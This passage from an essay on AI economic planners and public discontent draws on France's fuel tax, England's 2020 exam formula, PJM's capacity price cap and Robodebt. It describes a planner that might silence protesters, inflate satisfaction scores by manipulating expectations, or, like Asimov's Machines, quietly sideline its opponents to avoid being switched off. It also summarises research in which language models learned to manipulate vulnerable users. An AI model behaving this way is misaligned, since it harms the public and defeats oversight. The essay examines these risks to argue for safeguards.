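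### Support for rationing, carbon limits and lower growth

Rationing may be less unpopular than politicians expect. In *Public acceptability of climate-motivated rationing*, Oskar Lindgren and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,654 people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. About 38% found fuel rationing acceptable, compared with 39% for a fuel tax. People may accept the loss of choice because a ration gives rich and poor the same amount.

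In a much larger survey, of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that support for a climate policy depended mainly on whether people believed it would reduce emissions, would not hurt poorer people and would not hurt their own household. *Fighting Climate Change* also describes an experiment in which short videos explaining how the policies worked and who would benefit raised support, but videos showing the damage from climate change had little effect.

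Lower growth has fewer supporters. Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh (2016) found that most of 1,008 people surveyed in Spain thought growth and environmental protection were compatible, while about a third wanted the government to ignore growth as a goal or stop it. Opinion also changes with the economy. Gallup regularly asks Americans whether to put the environment first "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", or growth first even if the environment suffers to some extent. In 2000, during a boom, 67% chose the environment, compared with 36% in 2011, after a deep recession. If voters choose a growth target and an emissions cap in a good year, both could easily lose support by the sixth year, when they conflict.

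Swiss referendums show how far stated support for a limit can fall when people vote on it. In spring 2021 about 60% of people polled favoured a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights, but in June 51.6% of voters rejected it. In February 2025 almost 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to bring their whole economy within its share of the planetary boundaries in ten years, a goal close to what O'Neill and colleagues recommend.

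Surveys can also underestimate support, so a planner that drops every limit people dislike in advance could drop some they would later support. Fewer than 40% of people in Stockholm favoured a charge for driving into the city before a trial began in January 2006. Traffic fell noticeably, a narrow majority of the city's voters approved the charge that September, and by 2011 support was around 70%.

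### France's fuel tax

France introduced a carbon charge in 2014 and raised it every year, to €44.60 a tonne by 2018. The published schedule would have raised it to €55 in 2019 and €86.20 in 2022. Parson's correcting planner would do roughly the same, with future surcharges announced early so that people could buy different cars.

The French fuel tax increase due in January 2019 would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. A driver who used 1,500 litres a year would have paid almost €100 more, on top of earlier increases and a rise in the oil price. People in small towns and the countryside stood to lose most, because many had to drive to work. The government kept most of the money and had just replaced the country's wealth tax with a narrower tax on property.

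The people who lost out had no union or party of their own and organised through an online petition and Facebook. On 17 November 2018, about 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. Weeks of marches and riots followed. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and cancelled it the next day, and President Emmanuel Macron then promised about €10 billion in tax cuts and income support. The charge stayed at €44.60 for years.

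Some protesters also attacked the speed cameras that enforced another unpopular rule, a lower speed limit on country roads. By January 2019, according to the interior minister, vandals had put nearly 60% of the country's speed cameras out of action. An AI planner that relied on sensors would be vulnerable to the same kind of sabotage.

Returning the money to the public might not have been enough. In early 2019 Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked 3,002 French people about a new carbon tax that would pay every adult an equal share of the revenue. They estimated that about 70% of households would gain money, but only 14% of respondents expected to. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022) reports that giving people personal estimates of their gains changed few minds, and that opponents of the tax tended to dismiss good news about it. An AI planner with perfect figures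 would also struggle to change minds if people didn't trust it.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, but the predictions were generous. The exams regulator, Ofqual, therefore used a formula to keep national results close to those of earlier years, which in effect capped the number of high grades.

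The formula relied mainly on each school's past results, adjusted for how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams. In simplified form, if 10% of a school's chemistry pupils usually got an A, the top two pupils in a class of 20 got an A and the third did not, however good she was. Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' predictions in small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools had more small classes, so they benefited most.

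On 13 August pupils learned that the formula had set 39% of grades in A-levels, the exams that decide university places, below their teachers' predictions. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, newspapers reported individual cases, and members of the governing party complained. On 17 August Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade unless the formula's was higher.

The government gave way in four days, partly because the losers were easy to identify. Each of them could compare the formula's grade with one from a teacher who knew them. Few people under a carbon charge can make a similar comparison, since nobody tells them what they would have earned or paid without it.

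Dropping the cap made things harder for other people. About 38% of grades were an A or better, up from 25% the year before, and popular university courses had more qualified applicants than places. Ofqual then brought grades back to their old level by 2023, so later pupils needed better work to get the same grade.

### The price cap in PJM's auctions

In PJM's electricity market, people objected to a price, and politicians responded by limiting it. Besides buying electricity, PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power station owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM sets the price where the owners' offers meet a demand curve, a formula that sets a higher price when capacity is scarce.

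*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) reports that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year. Data centres were adding to demand, and household bills were about to rise. Households didn't have to protest, because Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. According to Utility Dive, the settlement that followed capped the price at about $325 for two auctions, when it could otherwise have reached about $500, and gave power plant owners a minimum of about $175 in return.

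The cap then became hard to remove. The White House and all 13 governors in the region backed an extension, and in April 2026 the commission approved it for two more auctions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). All three auctions held under the cap have ended at the maximum price.

For the auction of July 2026, PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) compares the result with a simulation that had no cap:

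| | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Price in most of the region (per megawatt-day) | $325 | $554.72 |
| Capacity bought (megawatts) | 138,318 | 138,395 |
| Total value | $16.4 billion | $29.7 billion |

A 500-megawatt plant would receive about $59 million a year with the cap and $101 million without it. The cap saved customers up to $13.3 billion, about $200 for each person PJM serves. The actual saving was smaller because some customers had already fixed their prices by contract.

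The missing 77 megawatts would hardly have mattered, but this doesn't prove that the cap was harmless, because the simulation reused offers that owners had made under the cap. PJM concedes that it doesn't know what they would have offered without it. The region also ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, with spare capacity of 14.7% instead of its 20% target. Maryland's governor put the total savings at $45 billion in the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Moore Locks in PJM Price Cap Through 2030* (2026), but that figure covers lower bills and leaves out the greater risk of blackouts.

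PJM planned to fill the gap by buying capacity separately in September. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM postponed the purchase after the commission approved only part of the plan. The next auction, capped at $337.83, is due on 9 December 2026. In late November, consumer advocates from five states asked the commission to delay it and make data centres buy their capacity separately. *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (Focal News, 2026) reports that PJM refused, partly because the cap already protects customers.

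### What a planner can do about discontent

An AI planner facing any of these protests could explain the limit, compensate the losers, make exceptions or change the target. It could also overlook evasion, or try to change or silence the people who object.

Compensation is the most promising option, but some designs weaken the incentive to save fuel. If a planner refunds a driver's fuel surcharge in full, she has no reason to use less fuel. If it pays her a fixed €100 based on her past driving, she still gains by driving less. But if each year's payment depends on the previous year's fuel use, using less fuel reduces her next payment, and the ratchet effect returns.

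People also have to notice the money they get back. Canada returned most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge through regular payments, but Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that many Canadians underestimated what they received and that the payments had done little to increase public support. The government ended the consumer charge in April 2025.

Under a fixed cap, exempting some emitters means that others have to cut more. Suppose a country that emits 500 million tonnes has to cut its emissions by 2%, to 490 million. If it exempts industries that produce half of the emissions, everyone else has to cut by 4%. The French government already gave road hauliers a partial refund of diesel tax and left jet fuel untaxed, which made the burden on ordinary drivers look less fair.

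Governments can avoid conflict over a limit for years by tolerating evasion. In 1974 the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save oil. By the mid-1980s most drivers on rural motorways were breaking it, and in 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on those roads. Tolerating evasion would cause more problems for a planner than it did for the highway police, because the planner relies on records of what people buy. If people buy a tenth of their fuel on the black market, the planner will underestimate how much they need and may plan for too little.

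Persuasion is legitimate if people can reject it. But a planner that sets prices can also reward people for giving in. Parson warns that it might be "a small step, easy to stumble over" from charging for pollution to paying people for conformity or obedience. For example, the planner could raise the price of coach hire on the day of a march and blame traffic.

Chinese officials have already misused an automated system in this way. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings travelled to Zhengzhou to protest and found that their pandemic health codes had turned red, which barred them from trains and public places. Officials had changed the codes of 1,317 depositors, most of them without a medical reason. The city punished five officials after a public outcry. If an AI planner had made the change, as one adjustment among millions, it might have been much harder to discover.

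### Scoring a planner on satisfaction

Making people's satisfaction part of the planner's objective may not prevent such abuses, because satisfaction is also a proxy, and a planner can raise it without improving anyone's life.

The easiest way to raise the average score in a life-satisfaction survey is to change who answers. Suppose 80 people rate their lives 7 out of 10 and 20 people rate theirs 2, so the average is 6. If half of the unhappy group stop responding, perhaps because the survey has become long and tedious, the average rises to 6.4.

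A planner could also change what people expect. Let x be what someone receives and e what they expect, on the same scale, and suppose that they report

S = 5 + x − e

Raising x by one unit and lowering e by one unit add the same amount to the score S. If a warmer home costs $500 and a month of gloomy news about fuel supplies costs $2, a planner that maximises S will choose the news. People would sincerely report being more satisfied, so a survey wouldn't detect the problem.

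Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues observed a similar effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). Language models trained to get good ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were open to it, for instance by encouraging harmful choices when those users wanted approval. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else. The experiment shows that average ratings and spot checks could easily miss such manipulation, but not how often real people would fall for it, since the users were simulated.

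Forbidding a planner to change anyone's preferences would go too far. Stockholm's drivers changed their minds because they experienced quieter streets, and a planner bound by their original opinions could never have run the trial. It is hard to write a formula that permits this kind of change but rules out changing preferences through gloomy news. One partial test is whether people still approve of the change after learning how the planner brought it about.

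It is safer to have an independent body measure satisfaction and report the results to voters, without including them in the planner's score. The vote that DeepMind used to choose a sharing rule has the same weakness as a survey if the system seeking votes can influence the voters.

Leaving satisfaction out creates a different problem. If a planner's score depends only on output and emissions, a protest counts only as lost output. Suppose a blockade of fuel depots costs $40 million a day. Withdrawing the surcharge would end the blockade but break the emissions cap. Meeting the organisers' demands in some other way might cost $200 million, while cutting off their phones would cost almost nothing. The planner could cut off the phones without any hostility to the protesters, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so. Lawmakers could ban that option, but, as with the electricity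 grid in Marklund and colleagues' example, there would be other ways to suppress the protest.

A planner that only clears protesters from the road would also lose information. A protest may be the first sign that the planner's objective omits something, as the objective in the two-good economy omitted damage to the river. If the planner ignores that sign, it will keep making the same mistake.

### Asimov's Machines

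Isaac Asimov's 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict" describes a planner that quietly handles its opponents. In the 2050s, four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy so well that war and unemployment have almost disappeared. Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and a food plant in China has to lay off workers.

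Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, are deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions. He wants to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that this is unnecessary because the Machines already allow for disobedience when they calculate. She says the Machines make the errors deliberately, and each error reduces a Society member's influence, for example by removing them from a senior job.

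The Machines must not harm humanity or let it come to harm. Calvin reasons that they expect humanity to suffer without them, and so protect themselves by moving their opponents aside as gently as possible. When Byerley asks one of them about the errors, it answers only that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin thinks it is sparing people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

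The story's logic is sound, though as fiction it isn't evidence about real AI systems. The Machines pursue human welfare rather than either of the crude objectives discussed above, and that gives them a reason to weaken anyone who might switch them off. Calvin may be right that people are better off, but nobody in the story can check, because the people who might have found a mistake lose their positions.

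Parson's correcting planner could easily do the same. If the owner of the bakery that earns $8 on costs of $100 campaigned against the planner, it could add a 1% surcharge to the bakery's supplies. This would take an eighth of the bakery's profit, and the owner would probably mistake it for a carbon charge. The owner would never find the pattern, but an auditor might if they could compare the surcharges of critics with those of similar firms.

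### Explanation, independent review and correction

Parson proposes that people affected by a decision should get an explanation, an independent review and, where the review finds a fault, correction or compensation. England's grading formula is a useful test of these safeguards because Ofqual offered some version of explanation and of correction or compensation, and discussed independent review.

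Ofqual published a 319-page report on its method on the day the results came out. The report openly described many of the formula's weaknesses in detail, but it didn't explain why an individual pupil had received a C. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in two Dutch survey experiments, one on a refused visa and one on suspected benefit fraud, that giving reasons for a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection. A planner should therefore give short, personal reasons. But people may also trust a convincing explanation of a wrong decision, so an explanation is much more useful if it includes figures they can check. Many victims of Australia's Robodebt could have spotted the error if their letters had said that their annual income had been divided by 26.

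In April 2020, four months before exam results came out in England, the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two experts for an independent review of its grading formula. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought would keep them from commenting on it for years, so the experts didn't take part. An independent review has to happen before the formula takes effect, and the reviewers have to be free to publish their findings.

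The appeals system was weaker still. Pupils couldn't appeal directly, and schools couldn't challenge the ranking or the formula. Two days after the results, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on practice exams, then withdrew them within hours. The number of grades the formula had lowered, about 280,000, was another obstacle. At an hour per appeal, reviewing them all would have taken about 170 people a full year.

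An AI could hear that many appeals in an afternoon, provided it was not a copy of the system that made the decisions. But appeals are designed to find mistakes in applying a rule, and the third-best chemist in the class of 20 had no mistake to report because the formula had worked as intended. Giving her an A would also have broken the cap unless another student lost one.

Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, but successful appeals didn't protect the scheme's other victims. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the averaged debts had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge his rulings, which were unpublished, and went on sending the same demands to other people for more than two years. Parson's list should therefore also require the planner to suspend a rule until someone has reviewed it when several appeals succeed for the same reason.

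### The case against easy override

All these safeguards make limits easier to undo, but some limits work only if people expect them to last. A French family choosing a car in 2018 had a reason to buy an electric one if it believed the carbon charge would almost double by 2022. After the government cancelled the increase, a published schedule gave families much less reason to buy one.

PJM's economists call their version of this problem a "credibility trap", in a May 2026 paper quoted in E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*. High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but they also prompt politicians to cap prices. Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance* describes how investors then expect more intervention and discount future revenue. Capacity stays scarce and prices stay high, which invites further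 intervention.

Suppose a new plant needs an average price of $350 per megawatt-day to be worth building. If the price is $555 in half of all years and $150 in the rest, the average is $352.50, and investors build the plant. With a cap of $325 and a floor of $175, the average falls to $250 and they don't build it, because the cap lowers the price by $230 in the good years while the floor raises it by only $25 in the bad ones.

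The argument is right about incentives, but it probably overstates what the cap has done so far. New Jersey's regulators point to obstacles unrelated to price and to doubts about how many data centres will be built. PJM held the July auction only about 23 months before owners had to deliver, which is too little time to build a large power station at any price. A higher price would therefore mainly have raised payments to existing plants. The cap is likely to do more damage the longer it lasts, because investors deciding today care about prices in the 2030s.

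A common compromise is to write the override into the rule. For example, a government could promise to sell extra emission permits whenever the price passes $100, so investors would know in advance when the cap would loosen. But announcing a price ceiling early doesn't make it hold if people can't afford it. PJM's demand curve already had a maximum price of about $500, and politicians lowered it as soon as a price came near enough to frighten voters.

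Long contracts may work better. In June 2026 PJM began matching large customers such as data centres with companies willing to build new plants, under contracts that often last ten years or more, according to PJM (2026). If politicians lower the auction price again, a plant with such a contract still receives what its customer agreed to pay. An AI planner could offer a similar contract to a steelworks that invests in cleaner furnaces, and voters could then change the carbon charge for everyone else without breaking a promise to the steelworks. But each contract it signed would leave voters less to change.
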